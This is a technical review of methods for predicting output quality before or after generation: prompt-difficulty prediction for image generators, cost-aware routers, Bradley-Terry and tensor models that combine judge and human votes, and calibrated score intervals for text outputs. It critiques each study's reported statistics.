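*PQPP* tests predictions against human grades for 10,200 prompts. Of these, 10,000 are captions from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 200 come from DrawBench, a set of test prompts for image generators. SDXL and GLIDE, an older and weaker generator, each made two images per prompt. At least three annotators then graded each image:

- 2 if it showed more than half of the things the prompt mentioned
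- 1 if it showed fewer
- 0 if it was realistic but unrelated
- −1 if it had visible distortions

Even with these instructions, agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It rose to 0.75 when the researchers merged the marks into "relevant" (2 or 1) and "irrelevant" (0 or −1). They therefore took a majority vote between "relevant" and "irrelevant" and averaged only the marks on the winning side. For example, marks of 2, 2 and −1 give an image a grade of 2. This makes the target steadier but discards disagreement between raters, which a forecast of one person's opinion would need to reflect.

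The predictors learned from 6,080 prompts, and the researchers tested them on 2,080 others. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human grades.

| Predictor | Uses the images? | GLIDE | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | No | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Number of dictionary meanings of the words | No | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| BERT, a small language model, trained on the grades | No | 0.57 | 0.28 |
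| Network that compares the images with one another | Yes | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| CLIP, a model that matches images to text, trained on the grades | Yes | 0.65 | 0.38 |

BERT's predictions explain about a third of the variation in GLIDE's grades but only 8% of the variation in SDXL's. SDXL's grades probably vary less, because it is the stronger generator and annotators gave most of its images the top mark. Each prompt's grade is also based on just two images per generator, so chance limits how high any correlation in the table can be. Giving CLIP the images improved its predictions, but the gain is small given that the images must be generated first.

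Simple features of the prompt barely predicted image quality. Longer prompts did slightly worse, as did prompts whose words have many meanings. The researchers also tried word length, the shares of numerals, proper nouns and prepositions, and several measures of how a prompt's words relate in meaning to other words. None had a correlation beyond 0.14 in either direction, so BERT's advantage must come from what the prompt describes. In the examples the researchers looked through, prompts about inanimate objects tended to produce good images, while prompts about people performing a specific action with an object, such as a tennis racket, tended to produce poor ones.

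The difficulty of a prompt also depends heavily on the generator. When BERT was trained on GLIDE's grades and tested on SDXL's, the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.15. In the other direction, it fell from 0.57 to 0.17. An agent that adds a new generator therefore needs new grades for it. BERT also predicted poorly on new kinds of prompts. When it was trained only on MS COCO captions and tested on DrawBench, the correlation was 0.24 for GLIDE and 0.17 for SDXL, and the SDXL result was not statistically significant.

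The researchers suggest sending easy prompts to GLIDE and hard ones to SDXL, but they illustrate this with a few examples and don't measure how much it would save. Studies of routers do measure the savings, although the routers are trained on automatic scores.

### Routing between a phone and the cloud

Xin and colleagues built RouteT2I, which they describe as the first router for image generators. It decides whether a small model on the user's device can handle a prompt or whether a large model in the cloud should. They measured quality with ten pairs of opposite phrases, such as "High definition photo" and "Low definition photo". An image's score on a pair is

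score = σ(match with positive phrase − match with negative phrase)

where CLIP supplies the matches and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers combined the ten differences between the two models' images into a single number, with values above 0.5 favouring the small model. The router learns to predict this number from the prompt. It uses the cloud only when the prediction falls below a threshold, which the operator sets according to how many cloud requests the budget allows.

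With Stable Diffusion 3 in the cloud and Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the device, the router sent half of the prompts to the cloud and achieved, by the researchers' measure, 84% of the quality gain from using the cloud for everything. Sending everything to the cloud would score only 80% on this measure, and random routing 40%, because the cloud model was slightly worse than the on-device model on one of the ten scores, visual harmony. On the other nine scores, the router achieved 78% of the cloud model's gain, still clearly better than the 50% from random routing.

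The router was much further from perfect on individual prompts. Xin and colleagues counted how often the chosen image was at least as good as the cloud model's. On this measure, the router's gain over random routing was only 26% of the gain that a router given the actual scores would have achieved at the same budget.

The more nouns a prompt contained, the more often the large model won. This fits with the weak results for word counts in *PQPP*, because a feature can be a poor predictor of image quality and still help predict which model will produce the better image.

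### Cost-aware routing

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Aware Routing for Efficient Text-To-Image Generation*, extended routing to a larger pool. Their system, CATImage, chooses among different generators and also among different numbers of noise-removal steps for the same generator, since more steps cost more and usually give a better image. For each prompt, it picks the option with the highest value of

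predicted quality − λ × cost

where λ is the price put on computation. Suppose a cheap option has a predicted quality of 0.70 and a cost of 1, and an expensive one has 0.76 and a cost of 10. With λ at 0.01 the values are 0.69 and 0.66, so the cheap option wins. With λ at 0.005 they are 0.695 and 0.71, and the expensive one wins.

If the predictions equal the true average quality for each prompt, this rule gives the highest overall quality for a given average amount of computation, because it weighs computation against quality at the same rate, λ, for every prompt. If one prompt gained less per unit of computation than another could, moving computation from the first to the second would raise the average quality. An operator can change λ without retraining.

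To create training targets, Li and colleagues generated four images per prompt with every option and averaged their scores on an automatic metric. They used 18,384 captions from MS COCO and 97,841 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that real users wrote, and held back a tenth of each for testing. They tried two ways of predicting the average:

- *Nearest neighbours* finds the 100 training prompts closest in meaning to the new one and averages each option's scores on them. It needs no training beyond an index of old prompts.
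- *A Transformer*, the type of neural network behind language models, takes CLIP's encoding of the prompt and outputs one predicted score per option.

The Transformer generally did slightly better than nearest neighbours. On MS COCO, with the compute needed to run SDXL for 22 steps, the Transformer reached a CLIPScore (a measure of how well an image matches its prompt) of 0.2840, and nearest neighbours reached 0.2832. The best single option, SDXL with 100 steps, scored 0.2822 with more than four times the compute. Training on several images per prompt instead of one made little difference. In a separate test, nearest neighbours scored 0.2828 with one training image per prompt and 0.2832 with three.

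The next table shows results for nearest neighbours on DiffusionDB at the budget where it did best. The last column shows results for an "oracle" with the same budget that knows every option's actual score on every prompt.

| Metric | Best single option | Router | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.336 |
| Sharpness | 0.131 | 0.137 | 0.146 |
| Aesthetic score | 7.010 | 7.042 | 7.385 |
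| ImageReward, a model of human preferences | 1.029 | 1.086 | 1.416 |

The router closed about 40% of the gap between the best single option and the oracle on sharpness, 15% on ImageReward, and 9% on the aesthetic score. On CLIPScore, any improvement was too small to see at this precision. No predictor could close the whole gap, because the oracle's choices also reflect which images came out well by luck. Sharpness may be easier to predict because it measures only fine detail in the pixels, which involves no taste or understanding of the prompt.

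Some of the reported savings don't depend on prediction. Li and colleagues report that the router matched the sharpness of 100-step SDXL at 0.13% of its cost. That is the cost of always using Infinity, the cheapest generator in the pool, which produced sharper images than 100-step SDXL on its own. In another test, with the generator FLUX.1-dev added, the router reached an aesthetic score of 7.109. They compare this with 6.983 for 30-step FLUX, which they call the best single model, but in their figures SDXL-Lightning scored 7.010 at about one seventy-fifth of the cost of FLUX.

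The router's advantage also disappeared on prompts from a new dataset. When trained on DiffusionDB, it reached a sharpness of at most 0.1152 on MS COCO, the same as SDXL-Turbo alone. A router trained on MS COCO captions reached 0.1166.

### Human grades and automatic scores are different targets

*PQPP* directly compares the two targets. The researchers trained BERT again to predict scores from HPSv2, another model of human preferences. BERT's correlation with its target rose from 0.57 to 0.81 for GLIDE and from 0.28 to 0.70 for SDXL. But HPSv2's own scores correlated at only 0.03 with the human grades of SDXL's images, compared with 0.48 for GLIDE's. For SDXL, a predictor could therefore forecast HPSv2's scores well and still provide almost no information about the human grades.

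HPSv2 may still be useful. It estimates which image people would prefer, which depends partly on how attractive the image is, while the annotators counted how much of the prompt the image showed. HPSv2 is probably also easier to predict because it always gives the same image the same score.

The routers' gains also shrank under a different metric. RouteT2I recovered 70% of the cloud model's advantage on HPSv2 and 58% on a similar preference model, compared with 50% for random routing. Li and colleagues trained a separate router for each of their four metrics and scored the chosen images with HPSv2. None of the routers beat using SDXL-Lightning for every prompt, which scored 0.304, and the router trained on aesthetic scores matched it at best. The router trained on CLIPScore fell as low as 0.277, below the 0.293 from always using Infinity.

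Li and colleagues also tested the Transformer router with people. They took 100 prompts for which the router had not chosen 22-step SDXL and asked 19 participants to compare its images with those from 22-step SDXL, which used the same compute on average. The participants preferred the router's image 52.4% of the time. This would be about two standard errors above an even split if all 1,900 choices were independent, but everyone judged images for the same 100 prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

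### Predictions that include the noise

A system can also predict which random noise will give a good image before generating anything. Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, trained predictors on the prompt and the noise together, then used the noise sample with the highest predicted score out of 100. For the generator DreamShaper, one predictor had a rank correlation of 0.73 with HPSv2 scores, yet choosing noise with it raised the average score only from 0.3461 to 0.3464. This is probably because the predictor mostly recognizes which prompts are easy, which produces a high correlation across prompts but doesn't help rank images of the same prompt.

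The metrics gave conflicting results here too. With SDXL, the best predictor's chosen image scored higher than an image from ordinary noise on 58 of 100 prompts under HPSv2, the predictor's training target, but on only 43 under ImageReward. The chosen image scored higher on all four of the study's metrics for just 16 prompts.

A predictor has more information once the generator has removed some of the noise. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports correlations above 0.7 between predictions from the early steps and final quality scores, and *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar method. The system can then abandon a weak image early, though it has already used some compute on it.

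### Calibration and intervals

None of the studies that predict from the prompt alone tests calibration or gives prediction intervals. *PQPP* reports only correlations. Li and colleagues rescale quality to a 0–1 range and treat it as a probability during training, but these values, like PerfGuard's suitability scores, don't give the chance that an image will be acceptable. Their selection rule would benefit from a calibration test, because if the predictor exaggerates the differences between options, the rule will choose expensive ones too often.

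Kim and colleagues report enough to estimate a rough interval. They trained a predictor on the prompt and the noise, then blanked out the noise to estimate a prompt's average PickScore over 20 images. On new prompts, the rank correlation was between 0.69 and 0.74 for four generators. The scores lie close together, so the average error they emphasize, below 4% of the score, is less impressive than it sounds. SDXL's prompt averages have a mean of 21.76 and a standard deviation of 1.31. If they follow a bell curve, always predicting the mean would give a mean absolute error of about 1.05, or just under 5%. The predictor's error was 0.64, or 39% lower. For PixArt-Σ, the generator with the largest errors, the reduction was 24%.

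If the errors for SDXL also follow a bell curve, a 90% interval would extend about 1.3 points on either side of the prediction, compared with 2.2 points if the prediction ignored the prompt. This interval is for the average score of 20 images, and an interval for a single image would have to be wider. Kim and colleagues could check the coverage of both kinds of interval, since they have 20 scored images for each of about 500 test prompts per generator.

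## Statistical models that combine human votes with automatic grades

Automatic grades are plentiful but can disagree with human grades, which are usually scarce. A statistical model can combine the two by learning mostly from automatic grades and then adjusting to a small number of human ones. The models in this section build on an old method for analysing votes.

### One strength per tool

Many human grades are votes between two outputs. The Bradley-Terry model turns such votes into a single strength for each tool:

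Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(B's strength − A's strength))

Two tools of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a tool that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) traces the model to papers from 1929 and 1952. The World Chess Federation uses it to rank players. The website Chatbot Arena (now called LMArena or Arena) uses it to rank language models from visitors' votes between the answers of two anonymous models.

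Suppose image generator A beat B in 30 of 40 votes, and B beat C in 20 of 30. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the gaps in strength are ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 2 = 0.69. Adding them puts A ahead of C by 1.79. This gives A odds of 6 to 1, or an 86% chance of beating C, even though nobody compared the two. If people had also voted between A and C, their votes might not fit this prediction. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, would then find the strengths that make all the observed votes most probable.

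Leaderboards usually stretch the strengths onto a larger scale. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French voting site, gives the common formula:

rating = 1000 + 400 × strength / ln 10

where the strengths average zero. In the example, A gets 1167, B gets 977 and C gets 856. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

The cheapest way to get more votes is to use an automatic judge. *JudgeArena* (2026) replaced the human votes in 2,000 LMArena comparisons of 20 models with a judge's votes, and the models' ratings moved by an average of 54 points. A shift of that size can turn an even match into a 58% to 42% one. *JudgeArena* calls the result a faithful approximation, which is fair for models hundreds of points apart but not for models with similar ratings.

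### Strengths that change with the prompt

The Bradley-Terry model gives each tool a single strength, so it can't represent a tool being better at some tasks than others. Suppose 30 of the 40 votes between A and B were about landscapes, and A won 27 of those but only 3 of the 10 about posters with lettering. The model still gives A a 75% chance of beating B on the next poster, though judging by the poster votes, the chance is probably closer to 30%.

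In *Predictive Human Preference* (2024), picking the higher-ranked language model predicted the winner correctly in 74.1% of decided matches. GPT-4, the strongest model by far in July 2023, won 85.1% of its 355 decided matches and lost about 53. These losses could mean that its strength varied with the prompt, but they don't prove it. Voters disagree, so even a model that is better on every prompt will lose some votes.

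In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) used votes from LMArena to estimate a general strength for each of ten language models, plus an adjustment for each of ten prompt categories, such as code or creative writing. Grok-4 ranked first for a mixture of categories typical of creative tasks and last for one typical of complex coding. In both cases the 95% interval for its rank contained only that one place. Qwen-Max ranked second on coding but ninth on creative tasks. Such clear results were uncommon, and for prompts with a single category, most of the intervals covered at least half of the ten places.

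Categories describe a prompt only coarsely. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model that reads the prompt itself and outputs a strength for each tool. The Bradley-Terry formula converts any two strengths into the chance that a voter will prefer one tool to the other. Training adjusts the language model to make the observed votes as probable as possible. A router can then send each prompt to the tool with the highest strength for it.

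The votes come from Chatbot Arena. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a catalogue entry for the released data, lists 128,287 comparisons among 53 models, each recorded as a win, a tie or a loss. Almost no prompt appears with more than one pair of models, so the language model has to estimate how all 53 would compare on a given prompt from similar prompts that other pairs answered.

Frick and colleagues found that the prompt-specific strengths described the models' performance better than the ordinary leaderboard did. In January 2025 their router took first place on Chatbot Arena, 25 points above the previous top model. A lead of that size means the router would win about 54% of decided votes against that model. This is a modest gain over always using the best single model, and the conditions were favourable because the router was trained and scored on votes from the same website.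 Arena has since trained a successor on more than five million votes. According to Arena's *Introducing Max*, it also reached first place, and Arena's *Multimodal Max* extends it to image generators.

### Skills, demands and sensitivities

Few organisations have votes on that scale. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, designed a model that learns about tools and prompts mainly from judges. It describes everything in terms of a small number of skills. Each tool has a level of each skill, each prompt has a demand for it, and each rater has a sensitivity to it. Every judge counts as a separate rater, while all the people together count as one. A tool's strength on a prompt, as a particular rater sees it, is

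strength = Σ (tool's skill × prompt's demand × rater's sensitivity)

with the sum running over the skills. The strengths form a table with three dimensions (tool, prompt and rater), which mathematicians call a tensor, and writing it as a sum of products is a tensor factorization.

A made-up example with two skills shows how a judge and a person can differ:

| | Lettering | Counting |
|---|---|---|
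| Generator A's skill | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Generator B's skill | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| The poster's demand | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| People's sensitivity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The judge's sensitivity | 0.5 | 1.5 |

For people, A's strength is 1.0 × 2.0 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.1, and B's is 1.25, so A leads by 0.85. For the judge, the strengths are 1.15 and 1.075, which is nearly a tie. The judge gives too little weight to lettering, but its grades still contain information about how well A and B spell. A few human votes may then be enough to correct the sensitivities.

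In practice nobody labels the skills. Maia Polo and colleagues set the number of skills to ten and let the fitting procedure find them, so a "skill" may not match any ability a person would recognise. They warn against reading much into the individual numbers and use only the resulting strengths.

Strengths become grades through cutoffs. For a vote with three possible results, the model needs two cutoffs, c₁ and c₂:

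Pr(B wins) = σ(c₁ − A's lead)

Pr(tie) = σ(c₂ − A's lead) − σ(c₁ − A's lead)

Pr(A wins) = 1 − σ(c₂ − A's lead)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). With cutoffs of −0.4 and 0.4 and a lead of 0.85, B has a 22% chance of winning, a tie has 17% and A has 61%. For a grade from 1 to 5 on a single output, the tool's strength replaces the lead, and there are four cutoffs. Each rater has its own, so a strict judge and a lenient one can see the same strength and give different grades. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case with one prompt, one rater and no ties.

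Two related papers simplify or extend this idea. *Who can we trust?* (2026) adds one reliability number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) derives limits on how precise estimates from such tables can be.

### Fitting judges first and people second

The fitting has two required stages and one optional one.

1. The procedure finds the tools' skills, the prompts' demands, and the judges' sensitivities and cutoffs that make the judges' grades most probable. It uses no human grades.
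2. It freezes the skills and demands, and finds the human sensitivities and cutoffs that make the human grades most probable.
3. If there are enough human grades, it can fine-tune all the numbers on them in small steps, stopping when predictions for a held-back portion no longer improve.

The second stage needs few human grades because it estimates few numbers. With ten skills, it estimates 12 numbers for votes (one per skill plus two cutoffs) and 14 for grades from 1 to 5 (one per skill plus four cutoffs). A model that had to learn each prompt's demands from human grades would have to estimate thousands.

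The procedure can learn a prompt's demands only after some tools have answered the prompt and judges have graded the results. It can then predict how another tool would do without running that tool. If no tool has answered a prompt, the procedure has no grades to learn from, whereas Prompt-to-Leaderboard needs only the prompt's text. An agent making a new poster would first have to generate images with one or two tools and have them graded, or use the demands estimated for similar old prompts, which the experiments did not test.

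### The test sets

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the model on three collections that already had human grades.

| Collection | Prompts | Tools | Human grades | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko (images) | about 1,000 | 4 | about 18,000 votes | 8 |
| BiGGen Bench (text) | 695 | 4 | 2,780 grades from 1 to 5 | 15 |
| LMArena (text) | nearly 5,000 | 10 | nearly 5,000 votes | 24 |

ToolMem's text experiment used data from BiGGen Bench, but the target here is the human grades that exist for four of the benchmark's models.

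*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Gecko. The part used in this test covers 12 skills, divided into 36 narrower ones. The lettering prompts, for example, separately test numbers, long texts, typefaces and nonsense words such as "fluff floop floof". The images come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Muse and Imagen. People voted on which of two images matched the prompt better, so the votes are weak evidence of which image was more beautiful.

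Wiles and colleagues also had people grade the images in three other ways, including answering separate questions about each part of the prompt. Annotators agreed less when voting between images than when using the more detailed methods. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, averaged 0.49 for votes on these prompts, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the separate questions. The choice of method could also change which generator ranked last. A model fitted to the votes predicts how people will vote, which may differ from what the same people would report after checking the details.

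For Gecko and LMArena, all the judges were the same small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with different instructions. Some compared two outputs, while others wrote a checklist for the prompt and counted how many items an output met. The instructions also gave the judges roles, such as a quality inspector, a fact-checker or a beginner who dislikes jargon. These roles produce some variety, but all the judges will probably miss any fault that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cannot detect. In a further test, the benefit of adding judges levelled off as their number grew.

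### How well it predicts votes

The researchers scored predictions by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the grade people chose. Lower is better, and like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule. A prediction of 61% for the actual result scores 0.49, and one of 22% scores 1.51. They repeated each test on 30 random splits of the human grades into training and test sets.

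Across the three collections, their model generally did better than a version that gave each tool a single strength, which shows that a tool's strength varies with the prompt. It also generally did better than a version with prompt-specific strengths but no judges, which shows that judge grades help when human ones are scarce. On Gecko, the version without judges also did well once it had plenty of human votes. Gecko has about 18 votes per prompt, enough to learn what a prompt requires from human votes alone, while LMArena has only one.

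On LMArena, the tensor model also beat a version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard. The researchers took the prompt descriptions from a released Prompt-to-Leaderboard model and trained the rest from scratch on at most a few thousand votes. The result supports the tensor model when there are few votes, but it doesn't show which method would predict better with the far larger number that Prompt-to-Leaderboard normally uses.

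Cross-entropy, like the Brier score, does not measure calibration separately. The model gives a probability for every possible grade, so a direct test of calibration would be easy, but Maia Polo and colleagues don't report one.

### Rankings from a tenth of the human grades

The next experiment ranked the tools within narrow categories using only 10% of the human grades, fewer than two per prompt on Gecko and fewer than one for every two prompts on BiGGen Bench. Imagen tied with SDXL on prompts that combine several objects and attributes, but was significantly worse on "additive" prompts, which ask for separate counts of different things, such as one cat and three dogs. With all the human grades, the order of the tools stayed roughly the same and the intervals became narrower.

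The additive category has 11 prompts and an average of fewer than two human votes per prompt. That gives about 20 votes in total, or three for each pair of generators. Alone, these votes could establish only a very large difference between generators. The rest of the evidence for the category's ranking comes from the judges and from human votes on other prompts, so the ranking depends on the assumption that ten skills describe them all.

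The method is also better suited to categories whose prompts make similar demands. The researchers call these categories cohesive and ranked tools only within them. On Gecko, the most cohesive categories had between 6 and 11 prompts. The 100 prompts about landmarks and the 32 about rendering numbers were no more alike than prompts grouped at random, so a single ranking for either category would mean little. This would be a problem for an agent that needs a generator for posters with dates and prices.

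The experiment may also slightly understate how many human grades the method needs. The researchers chose the number of skills after tests that used 80% of the human grades. Someone with only 10% of the grades would have to choose it with less information.

### Tools without human grades

*PQPP*'s results suggested that an agent needs new human grades whenever it adds a generator. If the tensor model is right, judge grades might be enough, because the first stage can estimate a new tool's skills without human grades. To test this, Maia Polo and colleagues took each tool in turn, removed all its human grades, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the tool's average grade, or the difference between its shares of wins and losses.

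The predictions were close to the true values on all three collections. On Gecko and LMArena, the model also usually predicted correctly whether a tool would win more often than it lost, which helps someone decide whether to try a new tool. But the predictions are for averages over hundreds of prompts, not single outputs, and two of the collections had only four tools each, while the third had ten. The tools were also broadly similar. If a new image generator made a kind of mistake that people notice and the judges don't, the judges' grades wouldn't reveal it. Another approach measures a judge's error rates on human-labelled outputs and corrects the average for them, but it has to assume that those rates also apply to the new tool.

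### Errors missing from the intervals

The model gives a confidence interval for each strength:

interval = estimate ± z × √(v′Σv / m)

Here m is the number of human grades, and v contains, for each of the ten skills, the tool's skill multiplied by the prompt's demand. The matrix Σ measures the uncertainty in the human sensitivities. For a single 95% interval, z is 1.96, but the researchers use a larger value so that there is a 95% chance that all the intervals in a comparison are correct. Ten times as many human grades make the intervals about a third as wide, because √10 is about 3.2.

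The formula treats the skills and demands as known exactly, although the first stage only estimated them. Maia Polo and colleagues call this a mild assumption because one can collect as many judge grades as needed, but they acknowledge that the intervals can be too narrow when judge grades are limited.

More judge grades cannot remove all of the first-stage error, though. On LMArena, only two tools answered each prompt, and the model has to estimate ten demands from those two answers. Grading the same answers again reduces the randomness in the grades but not in the answers. If one answer was poor by chance, the model may treat the prompt as demanding, and this mistake will affect its predictions for the other eight tools. The interval formula does not account for this source of error.

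It also treats the human votes as independent. In Gecko, people voted on the same images several times, so an odd image can influence several votes in the same direction. This would also make the intervals too narrow.

Fine-tuning changes the skills and demands to fit the human grades, so an interval formula that holds them fixed no longer applies. Maia Polo and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when the aim is accurate predictions and people have graded a fair share of the prompts, but advise against it when the intervals matter. Fine-tuning helps most on Gecko, so its users have to choose between the best predictions and a usable interval.

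The published experiments don't test how often the intervals contain a tool's true strength, which can't be observed directly. Simulated grades with known strengths would allow a direct check. On Gecko, one could also fit the model to a few votes per prompt and compare its predicted win rates with those in the held-out votes.

### Unknown is not the same as equal

The researchers used the intervals to compare two language models on LMArena prompts: Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For about 8% of the prompts, the whole interval for the difference in strength favoured Llama. For about 24%, the interval included zero, and the researchers counted these prompts as ties. They concluded that Llama could replace Gemini on about 32% of prompts "with no loss in performance".

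This does not follow for the 24%, because an interval that includes zero leaves open which model is better. Suppose the interval for Llama's lead runs from −1.5 to 0.2. Its midpoint is −0.65, at which the Bradley-Terry formula gives Gemini 66% of the votes, so replacing Gemini on such prompts would probably make the answers worse. Counting ties this way also means that having fewer human votes would make more prompts look like ties, because the intervals would be wider.

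Avelar Menendez and colleagues instead leave the order of two models open when the votes cannot determine it. On the shortest prompts in an older set of votes, a version of GPT-4 was clearly first of five models, and Vicuna-7B, a small open model, was clearly last. On prompts longer than about 1,127 tokens (word fragments), the interval for every model's rank ran from first to fifth. These wide intervals more likely reflect limited information about long prompts than equal performance, but the rule that produced the 24% would count Vicuna-7B as tied with GPT-4 on all of those prompts.

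To show that Llama is good enough, one must first decide how large a loss is acceptable. If Gemini may lead by at most 0.2, which corresponds to 55% of the votes, Llama qualifies only where the lower end of its interval is above −0.2. For example, an interval from −0.1 to 0.15 passes, but one from −1.5 to 0.2 fails. The 8% would all pass, but it is unknown how much of the 24% would.

Even the 8% depends heavily on the statistical model, because neither Llama nor Gemini had answered most of the prompts. The nearly 5,000 votes cover 45 possible pairs of ten models, an average of about 106 votes per pair. If Llama and Gemini were compared that often, only eight or nine of those votes would be on prompts where Llama supposedly wins. The estimate also calls for caution because, in the researchers' own analysis, eleven tags for qualities such as creativity, mathematics and code together explained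 only 1% of the prompt-to-prompt variation in the gap between the two models. The estimates may reflect real differences that the tags miss, or much of the variation may be noise from the first stage. Collecting new votes on both models' answers to a few hundred of these prompts would help to tell which.

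## Predicting text scores with an error range

The tensor model's intervals describe a tool's strength on a prompt, but a single output can be much better or worse than that strength suggests. Someone with a finished summary or translation needs a range for that text's score. Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) set up a benchmark for this task, which they call performance interval estimation, in *PIE*. The paper revises their earlier *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*.

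The revision keeps the earlier paper's main finding, that a simple regression predicts scores better than a judge does, and describes the regression's intervals as well calibrated. In the first version, the source of the figures below, even the best 95% intervals contained the actual score only 79% of the time.

### What the predictor has to do

The predictor receives a request and an output, and returns the most likely score and a 95% interval. The benchmark's 11 datasets cover summarization, translation, question answering, code generation and function calling (writing commands that operate other software).

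For ten of the datasets, Llama 3.2 11B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, generated three outputs per request. Hsu and colleagues scored most of these with another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which could compare each output with a reference answer. They also used automatic measures such as BERTScore, which estimates how close an output's meaning is to the reference, and FActScore, the share of claims in a biography supported by a source. This gave 27 sets of scores to predict, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictor has no reference answer, so it has to estimate the score given by a grader with more information.

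The regression method first reduces the model's apparent confidence to a single number. It then trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to convert that number into a score. Hsu and colleagues tried two sources for the number:

- *Consistency* measures how well the three outputs agree. The best version, DegMat, uses the similarity in meaning between each pair of outputs. Three biographies that tell the same story get a high value, and three that give different birthplaces and careers get a low one.
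- *Stated confidence* is the probability of being correct that the model reports, either along with its answer or in reply to a second request.

Consistency is informative because invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Checking consistency requires two extra outputs per request, while asking for confidence requires at most one short reply.

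All three outputs share one consistency value, so the regression predicts the same score for each. A user can take a low prediction as a sign that the request is probably too hard for the model, but can't use it to choose the best of the three outputs. Hsu and colleagues argue that being able to keep the output with the highest predicted score partly justifies generating the extra ones, but that would require a measure that differs between outputs.

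The alternative method uses a judge, also Llama 3.2 11B, that reads 4, 8 or 16 graded examples and then writes a score, a lower bound and an upper bound. These results are for a small model, and a current frontier model might do much better.

### Scoring the whole forecast

The main test of the intervals is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(x) is the predicted probability that the score will be at most x, and q is the actual score, then

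CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ q})² dx

where 1{x ≥ q} is 1 when x is at least q and 0 otherwise. For a forecast that names one score with complete certainty, this is simply the absolute error.

If the actual score is 0.5, a forecast of exactly 0.7 has a CRPS of 0.20, while one spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.0 has a CRPS of 0.12. If the actual score is 0.7, the exact forecast gets a perfect 0 and the spread-out one gets 0.05. Narrow forecasts therefore lower a predictor's average CRPS only if they are usually accurate.

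### Errors and coverage

The table shows averages over the 27 sets of scores.

| Predictor | RMSE | CRPS | Correlation | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on DegMat | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 79% |
| Regression on word overlap between outputs | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 74% |
| Regression on number of distinct meanings | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 5% |
| Regression on confidence stated with the answer | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 6% |
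| Regression on confidence stated afterwards | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 16% |
| Judge with 4 examples | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 51% |
| Judge with 16 examples | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 53% |

The first version's text reports an RMSE of about 0.29 and coverage of about 44% for the judge, but its detailed results average to the different figures shown here. Its CRPS table also repeats the regressions' RMSEs row by row, apparently by mistake, so only the table's averages are informative.

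As with ToolMem, the comparison lacks a baseline that always predicts the average score. The upper limit used there for such a baseline's RMSE, RMSE / √(1 − r²), averages about 0.16 across the 27 sets. DegMat's 0.14 is a modest improvement on that, the regressions on stated confidence are barely better than the baseline, and the judge is clearly worse than it.

The same holds for CRPS. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.16, a forecast with the right average and spread has a CRPS of about 0.09. Only the consistency measures with wide enough intervals have a lower CRPS.

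The judge's correlations were low, so it could hardly tell good outputs from bad ones, and it also failed to learn the typical score from the examples. This was clearest for the fluency of summaries, where nearly every summary scored close to 0.59. Copying the score of any one example would have given an RMSE of about 0.03, but the judge's RMSE was 0.36 after 16 examples, slightly higher than after four. A mismatch of scales may partly explain this error, because the fluency instructions use marks from 1 to 3, and a top mark of 3 becomes 0.6 when divided by 5.

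### Some scores are easier to predict

Consistency worked best on biographies. DegMat had a correlation of 0.72 with FActScore, and plain word overlap reached 0.77. Even the model's stated confidence reached 0.68 when the model gave it along with the biography. One would expect consistency to help here, because a biography contains many separate facts and a model that lacks them has to make them up.

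At the other extreme, DegMat's correlation with the nearly constant fluency scores was only 0.08, despite an RMSE of 0.02.

Hsu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of predicting a score depends more on the measure than on the task. For code generation, the regression had an RMSE of 0.08 on CodeBLEU, which compares a program's text and structure with a reference program, and 0.26 on Gemini's estimate of whether the program works. Much of this gap probably reflects how widely each measure varies, since the correlations, 0.56 and 0.46, are closer together. Predicting CodeBLEU accurately is also less useful to someone who needs working code.

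### Why the intervals were too narrow

The intervals based on the number of distinct meanings contained the actual score only 5% of the time, and for several datasets they never did. Hsu and colleagues attribute the narrow intervals largely to the random forest. When they replaced it with XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, the intervals contained the actual score much more often, but other measures got worse.

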